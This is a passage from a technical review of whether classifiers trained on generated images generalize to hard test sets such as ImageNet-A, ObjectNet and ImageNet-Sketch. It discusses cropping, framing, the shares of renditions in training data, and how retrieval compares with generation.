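The filter also skews comparisons between architectures. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, that both scored 75.75% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, the transformer scored 9.6% and the ResNet-50 0.2%. On ObjectNet, which no classifier filtered, the ResNet-50 scored 36.2% and the transformer 30.9%. AlexNet is almost 20 points less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but it scored higher on ImageNet-A, with 1.75%. A network scores higher on ImageNet-A if it makes different mistakes from the filter. Training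 on generated images probably changes a network's mistakes too, so the filter may favour models trained only on generated images.

The fairest comparisons between real-trained and generated-only models use the same architecture for both, other than ResNet-50. The ViT-B experiments by Fan and colleagues and by Askari-Hemmat and colleagues do this. Their real-trained models learned from the same photographs as the filter, which may lower those models' scores a little, so their measured lead over generated-only models is more likely too small than too large. Comparing two generated-only ResNet-50s is also reasonable, since neither shares training images with the filter.

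The filter lowers accuracy less in the 100-class experiments. A ResNet-50 trained on the real ImageNet-100 photographs scores 25.6% on the ImageNet-A classes it covers, probably because many of the wrong classes that the filter networks predicted are not among its 100 classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained their new ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, but it still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. Unlike sketches, these photographs don't seem to share a style that a classifier can learn.

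### Cropping photographs to the object

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the labelled object in each ImageNet-A photograph, then tested existing classifiers on the contents of the boxes.

| Classifier | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% |
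| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with adversarial training | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Some of ResNet-50's gain comes from the filtering, which selected photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any change to them would correct some of its errors. The other networks were not used in the filtering but still improved. ResNeXt-101 gained 29 points, and the rest gained between 11 and 25.

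Cropping both removes the surroundings and enlarges the object. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on the crops with the object at roughly its original size. Its accuracy was 16.9%, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the surroundings and one third from enlarging the object.

Measurements of the ImageNet-A photographs show that many of the objects are small. In 41% of the photographs, the object's longer side is at most a quarter of the image's width or height, so the object fills no more than a sixteenth of the picture. In another 29%, the object spans more than half the image in at least one direction. ResNet-50 recognised only 11.9% of these larger objects after cropping, and 13.8% when the crops were twice as large. Many ImageNet-A photographs must therefore be hard for reasons other than framing.

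Li and colleagues then built a harder set from the crops that ResNet-50 still got wrong, with each object framed about as tightly as in ImageNet. The best classifier recognised 49.6% of these 3,286 images. Two people who had studied the classes recognised 79.5% and 76.7% of a 600-image sample.

Cropping to the labelled object also helps on ObjectNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* tested six networks on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, one network's accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Barbu and colleagues had published higher accuracies for whole photographs, and compared with those the gain was only 10 to 15 points. Even with cropping, the six networks remained well below their ImageNet accuracy. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a clear improvement from cropping ObjectNet photographs, for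 networks trained on much larger datasets.

A box also indicates which object the label refers to. If a photograph labelled "banana" also shows a keyboard, the answer "keyboard" counts as an error even though it correctly names an object in the picture. Some of the improvement from cropping therefore comes from making the task less ambiguous.

### Zooming without knowing where the object is

Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the centre, a simpler change that needs no bounding boxes. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, more than half the gain from cropping by hand.

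Zooming to the centre works because most of the objects are there. Taesiri and colleagues compared crops from nine positions at many scales. For ResNet-50, the centre did better than the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, compared with one to five points on the other test sets. Small central objects would produce this pattern, since off-centre close-ups miss them. Object position is therefore not what makes either set unusual.

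Taesiri and colleagues also report how often at least one of 324 crops gave the correct answer. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, this was 66.7%. However, 324 independent random guesses among 200 classes would include the correct one with probability

1 − (199/200)^324 ≈ 80%.

The network's predictions on different crops of one photograph are not independent, so the 66.7% does not mean that the network is worse than guessing. But it is also not a useful estimate of what better framing could achieve.

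A more practical method is to combine the predictions from many close-up crops and take the most confident answer. This raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 9.6% to 24.7% on ImageNet-A, but only from 30.9% to 32.9% on ObjectNet. ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 36.2% to 34.6%. Framing seems harder to correct on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-A without knowing which object the label refers to.

Taesiri and colleagues ran an automatic detector on the shared classes and counted more objects per photograph in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than in ImageNet. The difference was much clearer for ImageNet-A. For ObjectNet, the p-value was about 0.02 even with a large number of photographs, which suggests that the difference is small.

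CLIP scored 71.3% on ImageNet-A and 66.3% on ObjectNet with normal framing, and zooming to the centre lowered its accuracy on both. A classifier can therefore overcome small objects and clutter, at least when it has learned from enough varied images.

### Changing size, position and background separately

Cropping changes an object's size, position and background at once. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, controlled these separately by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and filling the gaps with an inpainting model. They then pasted each object back at one of three sizes, in either the centre or the top right corner, using the background from the original photograph or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 76.1% on the unaltered photographs.

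| Object's share of the image | Original background, centre | Original background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Shrinking the object from 25% to 6% of the image lowered accuracy by 27 points on its original background and by 38 on a random one. Replacing the background lowered accuracy by 19 points for the largest objects and 30 for the smallest. Moving the object to the corner never lowered it by more than about six points. Position mattered more for a ResNet-50 trained with heavier augmentation, but size and background still had larger effects.

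These results fit the cropping experiments well. The smallest objects here fill a sixteenth of the image, and 41% of the objects in ImageNet-A are that small or smaller. Objects in ordinary ImageNet photographs fill about half the image on average. However, the pasted objects are rectangular and have visible edges, which could make the images harder to classify for reasons unrelated to size or background.

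### Viewpoint, texture and labels

No comparable experiment separates viewpoint from the other difficulties in ObjectNet. The accuracy gap that remains after cropping could be due to unusual poses, lighting, blur or objects that differ from those in ImageNet.

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, studied such factors on the ordinary ImageNet validation photographs. Annotators compared each photograph with three typical pictures of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, including pose, background, size and texture. For each factor, the researchers then calculated

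error ratio = error rate on photographs with that factor / error rate on all photographs.

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratio was slightly above 2 for unusual texture, for objects blocked by something else, and for uncommon subtypes of a class. Pose was among the factors that caused the fewest problems.

The poses in ObjectNet may still be hard. Annotators marked pose as different in about 80% of the ImageNet photographs, so the category includes many ordinary variations, while ObjectNet deliberately includes much rarer ones, such as chairs lying on their backs. The study suggests that texture and occlusion deserve as much attention as pose in generating difficult training images.

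Random cropping during training made classifiers more robust to pose changes and partly visible objects, but less robust to small objects. Classifiers trained only on generated images are often trained with heavy cropping, which could make a shortage of small objects in their training images worse.

Wrong labels explain only a little of ImageNet-A's difficulty. Li and colleagues removed 127 photographs, or 1.7% of the set, because they contained objects from several classes or because volunteers couldn't find the labelled object. Wrong labels matter more among the photographs that good classifiers still get wrong. Taesiri and colleagues searched several test sets and collected the images that CLIP failed to recognise in any of 324 crops. After cleaning this collection, they estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still wrong.

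### Does framing explain the gap for generated images?

Sariyildiz and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's images show large, central objects, while real ImageNet photographs have more varied settings and sometimes show several objects of the same class. This suggests that models trained only on generated images do badly on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet because their training images lack small objects and clutter, rather than because the images look unrealistic.

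The best evidence for this explanation comes from the scene prompts in their ImageNet-100 experiment. The generated sets below are all the same size and were made with a guidance scale of 2.

| Training images | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet-A top-1 | ImageNet-A top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 63.5% | 13.7% | 45.1% |
| Name and definition | 64.8% | 14.0% | 48.8% |
| Name and parent category | 63.4% | 14.9% | 49.1% |
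| Name, parent category and scene | 63.1% | 21.9% | 63.1% |
| Real photographs | 87.4% | 25.6% | 68.7% |

Adding the parent category raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 1.2 points, while adding the scene as well raised it by another 7.0. This closed about two thirds of the gap to the real-trained model without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs. If about 20 of the 100 classes occur in ImageNet-A, as expected if they were chosen at random, the seven points represent roughly 50 photographs. That is probably too many to be explained by which test images happened to be chosen, though repeating the experiment with different random seeds would make the result more secure.

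Besides changing the background, the scene prompts may have made objects smaller, added clutter or produced more unusual combinations, and some of the images lacked the intended object. Sariyildiz and colleagues did not measure object size, so their result does not show which change helped. At a guidance scale of 7.5, adding the scene to the prompt raised ImageNet-A accuracy by only 2.6 points, and accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose.

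Real training photographs also tend to show large, central objects, so framing can explain the gap only if generated images are framed even more uniformly. *HiddenObjects* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that generators are biased toward larger objects. It used diffusion models to find plausible places for objects in photographs, and the resulting boxes were mostly medium or large. Objects filling 0.01% to 0.1% of the image were the most clearly underrepresented, but almost all ImageNet-A objects are larger than that.

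A more serious problem is that generated-only models do not seem to be especially weak on hard photographs, as Fan and colleagues' results already suggested. The table below compares these models' disadvantage on ImageNet-V2 and on the harder sets, measured as the real-trained model's odds of a correct answer divided by the generated-only model's odds. A larger number means a larger disadvantage.

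| Experiment | Odds ratio on ImageNet-V2 | Odds ratio on the harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, ViT-B, 64 million images from captions | 1.8 | 1.2 (ImageNet-A) |
| Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, ViT-B, 9.1 million images | 2.5 | 2.7 (ImageNet-A) |
| Bansal and Grover, ResNeXt-50, 1.3 million images | 6.1 | 2.8 (ObjectNet) |

Models trained only on generated images probably trail real-trained models mostly because they are weaker on photographs in general, rather than because of how the generated images are framed. If framing were the main problem, the gap should be clearly larger on the harder sets, but it is smaller in two of the three comparisons and about the same in the other. ImageNet-V2 favours real-trained models, which could hide some effect of framing. Better framing may still improve accuracy on ImageNet-A, as the scene prompts did.

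### Testing framing and realism separately

One could test this directly by training the same vision transformer on four image sets of equal size, two with objects from real photographs and two with generated objects. In each pair, one set would show large objects on simple backgrounds and the other would show small objects in cluttered scenes. If framing explains the gap, real and generated objects should give similar accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet when their framing matches. If the gap remains, the likely cause is something about the generated objects, such as their texture, lack of variety or wrong labels.

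The cut-and-paste method from *Corner Cases* could produce these sets. Prompts alone would not give enough control, at least with early generators. In a test of 100 prompts in *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023), Stable Diffusion 1.5 never produced objects with both the requested sizes and positions, while a system designed for this task succeeded 14% of the time.

An easier first step would be to take existing pairs of models, one trained on real images and the other only on generated images, and test them on whole and cropped photographs. Bounding boxes already exist for ImageNet-A, the shared ObjectNet classes and the ImageNet validation set. If framing is a particular problem for models trained only on generated images, cropping should help them more than it helps models trained on real images, and this extra benefit should be larger on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than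 on ImageNet.

### Scores of leading vision models

*DINOv3* (2025) compares large image encoders by training a new final layer for each on ImageNet photographs while leaving the encoder unchanged. The scores below are for three of the strongest encoders and for DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3.

| Encoder | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| PE-core | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | 86.9% | 79.0% |
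| SigLIP 2 | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv2 | 81.7% | 66.4% |

PE-core and SigLIP 2 were trained on images paired with text, while DINOv3 was trained on images alone. All four encoders received images 448 or 512 pixels wide instead of the usual 224, which shows small objects in more detail.

The best score on ImageNet-A is close to the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. These encoders are far more accurate than models trained only on generated images, but they learned from much larger datasets, so the difference does not measure the effect of using generated images.

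ObjectNet is now harder than ImageNet-A, although the original ResNet-50 scored about 36% on ObjectNet and almost nothing on ImageNet-A. Much of ImageNet-A's original difficulty was specific to the networks of its time. Its photographs also came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warn that large web collections may include images from the same sites. Such overlap is less likely for ObjectNet, whose photographs were taken for the dataset.

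## Tests of whether sketches and renditions were new to the generator

Adding Stable Diffusion's images to ImageNet raises accuracy on sketches and renditions by about 15 points. Whether that counts as generalization depends on what the classifier was trained on. ImageNet contains few drawings, so a cartoon lighthouse is an unfamiliar kind of picture for a classifier trained only on ImageNet, but probably not for one trained on images from a text-to-image model.

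The generator first learns from web pictures, which include many paintings, cartoons and toys. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 32.9% of the training images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, more than 191 million pictures, contain artwork. The generator then makes new images of the ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons and toys, and the classifier learns from these with the class labels attached. A good score on ImageNet-R may therefore reflect ordinary learning from examples the classifier received through the generator.

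Any test of unfamiliar styles that starts from a pretrained network raises similar doubts. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) repeats its experiments with DINOv2, partly because other pretrained networks may have been trained on images in the test styles.

If the second-hand argument is right, training on images from a generator that never saw renditions should bring little or no gain on renditions. The ImageNet-only generator and the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion did bring little or no gain on sketches, but each also differed from the original Stable Diffusion in other ways.

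### How closely the generated images resemble each test set

Bansal and Grover's FID measurements fit the second-hand argument. Compared with the ImageNet photographs, their generated images were 38 points closer to ImageNet-Sketch and 35 closer to ImageNet-R, but 31 further from ObjectNet and 44 further from ImageNet-V2. The changes in ResNeXt-50's accuracy after mixed training follow the same order, at +15.1, +14.0, −1.2 and −2.0 points.

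Two unrelated rankings of four test sets would agree completely one time in 24, so the match is suggestive but not strong. The distances are also unreliable because there are few test images per class, especially in ImageNet-V2, which has only ten. FID uses the covariance of the features, usually 2,048 numbers per image, and a covariance estimated from ten images can capture variation in at most nine directions.

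A small distance also doesn't show where the resemblance came from, because any generator that draws competent sketches will produce images close to ImageNet-Sketch, however it learned to draw them.

### ImageNet classifiers and CLIP on generated images

Bansal and Grover also ran the test in the other direction, by giving their 50,000 generated test images to existing classifiers.

| Classifier | Real validation photographs | Generated images | Difference |
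|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet-1K | 79.3% | 55.9% | −23.4 |
| ViT-L, trained on a larger ImageNet, then ImageNet-1K | 88.5% | 66.2% | −22.3 |
| MaxViT-XL, trained on a larger ImageNet, then ImageNet-1K | 88.3% | 68.6% | −19.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 81.3% | 64.1% | −17.2 |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 68.3% | 71.9% | +3.6 |

Every classifier trained on ImageNet lost 17 to 23 points, while CLIP without fine-tuning gained 3.6. This is the result to expect from the second-hand argument, because CLIP and Stable Diffusion both learned from web pictures, so the generated images should resemble CLIP's training data.

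But CLIP's good score may also come from Stable Diffusion's use of a CLIP text encoder to process prompts. When Stable Diffusion draws a butterfly for "papillon", CLIP may also match the picture to that word and be marked correct, while an ImageNet classifier, trained on papillon as a dog breed, gets it wrong. The prompts also used the templates that CLIP's developers wrote for testing it. Bansal and Grover attribute CLIP's good score to this kind of agreement between the generator and its encoder.

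Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy on real photographs by 13 points and lowered it on generated images by almost 8. The fine-tuning may have made CLIP worse at recognising cartoons or taught it ImageNet's meanings for the class names. When Bansal and Grover removed images that matched their class name poorly, the accuracy losses shrank to between 12 and 18 points, so faulty images account for part of the gap. However, they used CLIP to pick the faulty images, which again favours CLIP.

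Scoring generated photographs and generated renditions separately would help explain why ImageNet classifiers lose accuracy on generated images. If they lose accuracy mainly on renditions, unfamiliar styles are the likely cause. If they lose just as much on images prompted as plain photographs, the labels or the overall look of the generator's images matter more.

### Removing close matches from CLIP's training data

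Researchers have tested the exposure argument more directly by changing CLIP's training data. These experiments involve no generated images, so they apply to generated training sets only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because CLIP's web data and Stable Diffusion's both come from the LAION family of collections.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in a LAION collection of about 400 million pictures, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no similar counterpart in its training data and up to 69% on duplicated ones.

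To find out how much of CLIP's performance depended on such matches, they made LAION no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is. Let s(t, x) be the similarity of test image t to training image x, measured with CLIP features. For each test image, they found its closest match in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image x with

s(t, x) > max s(t, x′), where x′ ranges over the ImageNet training images.

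The study started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images plus the ImageNet training set. It removed 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R, but fewer than 400,000 for each of the photographic test sets. It then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

| Training data | ImageNet | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
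| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by only 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score roughly 14% on sketches, so CLIP kept about 85% of its 36-point advantage over such a model. Close matches to the test images therefore explain little of that advantage.

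But the deletion left many drawings in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar sketches of dogs and kept sketches of most other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that CLIP could still have learned what sketches in general look like.

### Removing renditions altogether

A year later, an overlapping group removed the whole category of renditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases. They judged mainly by texture, counting images with fine natural texture as photographs and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then used these labels to train automatic filters, set strictly enough that about 98% of the images selected for each category belonged there.

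By this count, between 7.9% and 13.9% of the LAION images were renditions, depending on how strict the filter was. The figure for ImageNet was between 0.4% and 1.2%. After all the deletions, at least 6.4% of the data from the 2023 experiment was still renditions.

They then trained CLIP on sets of 57 million images that differed in their share of renditions. The table gives average accuracy on five photographic test sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and on seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

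| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random LAION sample | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions nearly halved, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The comparison between the last two rows is the most convincing because the filters also discarded most of the ambiguous images that a random sample contains. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so a somewhat larger collection of photographs is unlikely to eliminate it.

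These results closely resemble those from training on a mix of real and generated images. If Bansal and Grover used all 80 templates equally often, the 34 that name renditions account for about 550,000 of their generated images, or roughly a fifth of the combined training set. In the CLIP experiment, renditions made up 23% of the third training set. In both cases, accuracy rose by 14 to 19 points on renditions and barely changed on photographs. Real renditions are evidently enough to produce this pattern without a generator.

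The analogy has gaps. CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels, and Bansal and Grover added images where the CLIP experiment swapped them. The method of training probably matters less than the data, though. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, compared CLIP models trained on several web collections with CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs and their original web captions. The first group had high effective robustness, while the second had none. (With a second home test, Shi and colleagues found that most of the first group's advantage disappears as well.)

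Mayilvahanan and colleagues also checked whether the few renditions in ImageNet help ordinary classifiers. They trained some ResNet-50s on only the clear photographs in ImageNet and others on random ImageNet samples of the same size. Both groups had about the same accuracy on every test set. The drawings that ImageNet's annotators missed therefore contribute little to the rendition accuracy of the models trained on real images in the earlier comparisons.

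### Sketches of other objects

Removing all renditions at once doesn't show whether a classifier needs sketches of the objects in the test, sketches of anything, or just a variety of styles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities separately in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models on photographs plus chosen parts of DomainNet, keeping the size of the training set similar, and tested them on sketches of a fixed group of classes. As before, none of the images came from a generator.

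| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
| Clip art, infographics, paintings and quick drawings | 30.1% |
| These four styles and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| These four styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The full gain is 24.8 points. The four other styles accounted for 10.6 of these without any DomainNet sketches, and adding sketches of unrelated classes brought the total to 17.4. So about 70% of the gain required no sketch of any tested class. CLIP had learned something about sketches, or about drawn images in general, that carried over to new objects.

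No mixture of other styles helped much on quick line drawings. Accuracy was 28.1% when the training set included sketches of some of the DomainNet classes but not the tested ones, compared with 30.1% when it included no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. Replacing those sketches with sketches of classes outside the list of possible answers removed the drop in accuracy, which supports this explanation.

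In Bansal and Grover's main experiment, Stable Diffusion generated images of every class in every style. This matches the last row of the table, where the model was trained on sketches of the tested classes, so it doesn't test generalization to new styles. Prompting only for photographs comes closer to such a test, and it produced about a third of the gain on sketches.

A better test would be to generate sketches for half of the ImageNet classes and only photographs for the rest, then score the two halves of ImageNet-Sketch separately. Researchers would need to check for the shortcut that Kempf and colleagues found, since a classifier could learn that sketches always belong to the half that had them in training.

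### Replacing generated images with images from the generator's training data

The second kind of control uses generated training images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* compares them with real images from LAION-2B, the two-billion-image collection that Stable Diffusion was trained on. If a generator only reproduces information from the web images it was trained on, training a classifier directly on the relevant web images should work at least as well.

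Earlier comparisons often set images generated for the target classes against a general web collection. The two sets therefore differed both in whether the images were generated and in whether they were chosen for the task. Retrieving real images for the same classes removes the second difference.

The researchers retrieved images in two ways. One method took every image whose caption contained a class name. The other turned each class name into search phrases using CLIP's templates, then took images whose own CLIP features or caption features were most similar to those of the phrases. For the generated set, a language model wrote captions for each class and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from them. In both sets, the researchers kept the 30% of images in each class that best matched the class name, and they removed retrieved images that duplicated test images. They then fine-tuned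 a CLIP model on each set and tested it on five tasks covering ImageNet, textures, aircraft, cars and flowers.

Retrieved images matched or beat the same number of generated ones on all five tasks. The largest difference was on aircraft, where 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. These scores come from a new final layer trained on real labelled aircraft. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones, and adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, fine-tuning on generated images sometimes made CLIP worse, even where retrieved images improved it.

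The theoretical argument for retrieval rests on the data processing inequality. Let D be the generator's training data, X the generated images, and Y whatever the classifier needs to know, such as what a sketched snake looks like. If X depends on Y only through D, then

I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; D),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Generated images can't contain more information about sketched snakes than the web pictures did.

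This is true but less restrictive than it sounds. The condition doesn't quite hold for Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder OpenAI trained on a separate, unreleased collection, or for prompts written by a language model. The inequality also concerns the information in the whole collection, not what a classifier can learn from a million images in a limited number of training steps. A generator that turns two billion loosely captioned pictures into a balanced, labelled set for 1,000 classes could be very useful without adding any information.

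It is unclear how far the results apply to ImageNet-R, because the experiment measured accuracy on ordinary test images and left robustness to future work. Its CLIP model had also been trained on LAION-2B, which includes drawings from the web, before fine-tuning began. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* cites an earlier experiment closer to mixed training, which trained ResNets from scratch. Adding retrieved images worked better than adding generated ones when the ImageNet sample was small, but the two worked equally well when added to the full training set.

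To settle the question for renditions, someone would have to retrieve 1.3 million LAION pictures with the 80 templates, add them to ImageNet, and train the same ResNeXt-50. A gain of 15 points or more on ImageNet-Sketch would mean that the generator did no more than an image search could. A much smaller gain would mean that the generator adds something retrieval doesn't, perhaps cleaner labels or drawings of objects that few people have drawn.

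### Usefulness and recombination

The source of the ability doesn't matter to someone who only needs a classifier for drawings. The argument that the ability came second-hand, from drawings the generator had already seen, counts against the claim that generated images make classifiers better at handling unfamiliar kinds of image.

Retrieval isn't always possible, because many companies don't publish their generators' training data and privacy rules may keep other collections closed. At the time of the retrieval experiment, the early Stable Diffusion models were the only modern text-to-image generators with open training data. The supply of suitable pictures is also finite. A search through two billion images found only 139,000 usable pictures of the aircraft models, while a generator can keep making more.

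A generator may also combine things that appeared only separately in its training data. After training on photographs of radiators and embroidery of flowers, it might produce an embroidered radiator that exists nowhere on the web. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* suggests generating such missing combinations, which retrieval can't supply. A classifier trained on them would learn from combinations that no picture in the web collection showed, although each element appeared there.

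Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence that a generator can learn an artistic style from a small number of examples without earlier training on art. They trained a text-to-image model on 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar art. They avoided CLIP's text encoder, which may encode what paintings look like, and used one trained on text alone. They then fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 9 to 50 paintings by a single artist. The model could then depict new scenes in that artist's style, and 76% of participants in a user study judged its pictures closer to the style than those Stable Diffusion produced from the artist's name. Stable Diffusion did better when it was given example paintings through a different method, so its extensive training on art gave it an advantage.

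An analysis of which training images most influenced the generated pictures is consistent with recombination. The top five were all paintings for a picture in the style of Picasso, but photographs for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein.

Other generators have produced art with even less exposure to it in training. *Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models* (2022) describes a model trained only on ImageNet that makes painting-like images when it retrieves from a database of paintings during generation. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) reports painting styles from a model trained on no human art at all. Invented styles might not help on ImageNet-R, though, because its renditions are in styles that people use.

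Recombination seems to work less well on images very unlike anything in the generator's training data. *Free-Lunch Augmentation by Revisiting Diffusion-Based Data Generation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two other generators to make variations of training images. The variations kept the original content of familiar kinds of image but largely destroyed the content of unfamiliar kinds. Simple flips worked consistently on both. The paper attributes this to the generator failing to separate noise from content in unfamiliar images and filling in content from its training data. The task was object detection, so the effect on a classifier could be smaller.

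No published study appears to have trained classifiers on images from a generator without renditions in its training data, apart from generators trained on ImageNet alone. A good first test could use Ren and colleagues' photograph-only model to generate photographs of the ImageNet classes, then generate the classes again after training it on a few dozen sketches, and compare the resulting classifiers on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-R would be a less clean test because Ren and colleagues found 29 sculptures in a sample of 10,000 filtered training images, and their list of art categories doesn't include toys or plush objects, which ImageNet-R counts as renditions.
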